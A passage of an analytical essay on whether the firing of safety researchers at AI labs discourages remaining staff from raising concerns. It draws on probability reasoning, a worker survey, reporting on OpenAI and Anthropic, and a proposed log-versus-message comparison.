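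Dismissals of safety researchers could still make people more afraid to raise concerns, even if the dismissals were entirely justified. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the company punishes people for raising concerns. She thinks such a company has a 30 percent chance of firing safety researchers in a given year, and a fair company has a 10 percent chance, because people do sometimes break rules. After hearing about a dismissal, she should raise her estimate from 20 to 43 percent (0.06 ÷ 0.14). She has reasoned correctly and still thinks the company is more likely to be fair than not, but she is now more afraid to speak up.

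Publishing the evidence would help her decide, but a company may have legal or privacy reasons not to. Protests by the people it fired can also spread the fear. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". An employee who had paid little attention to the dismissals might well become cautious after reading that.

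Clearer rules would help whichever account is true, because an employee who knows exactly what she may tell METR has less reason to avoid its staff altogether. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

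### What lab staff report about themselves

We can learn little from public cases about people who stay silent, and few surveys of lab staff exist to fill the gap. In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*).

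These reasons fit the prediction about careers, but the 82 percent figure is weak evidence about safety teams. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so an engineer who once doubted a sales claim and said nothing would count. Because the question was about staying silent when speaking up felt risky, it could also miss people who kept quiet because they thought nobody would act.

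Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described open disagreement about whether to release the newest models and even whether to keep training new ones, so some bad news is circulating. But employees at several labs also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Warnings may not be reaching executives, or executives may hear them and weigh them differently, which would be a disagreement about the decision rather than a failure of reporting.

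Both companies told Mills that they do slow down for safety. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI pointed to new requirements that could slow its releases. If safety staff know that one of their warnings caused such a delay, they have some evidence that raising concerns is not futile.

These worries are older than the labs' recent growth. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. Anthropic had far fewer employees then, so a larger hierarchy can't be the only reason people there are worried.

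OpenAI could find out whether the October dismissals made its staff quieter by comparing its test logs with its internal messages from the months before and after. The logs should record what safety staff found, and the messages how much of that they passed on, how quickly and in what words. If the dismissals frightened people, staff should have softened, delayed or withheld ambiguous findings more than clear ones, and those who work with outside organizations should have become more cautious than those who don't. If neither group changed, the three researchers were probably wrong about the chilling effect, even if they were right about why OpenAI fired them.
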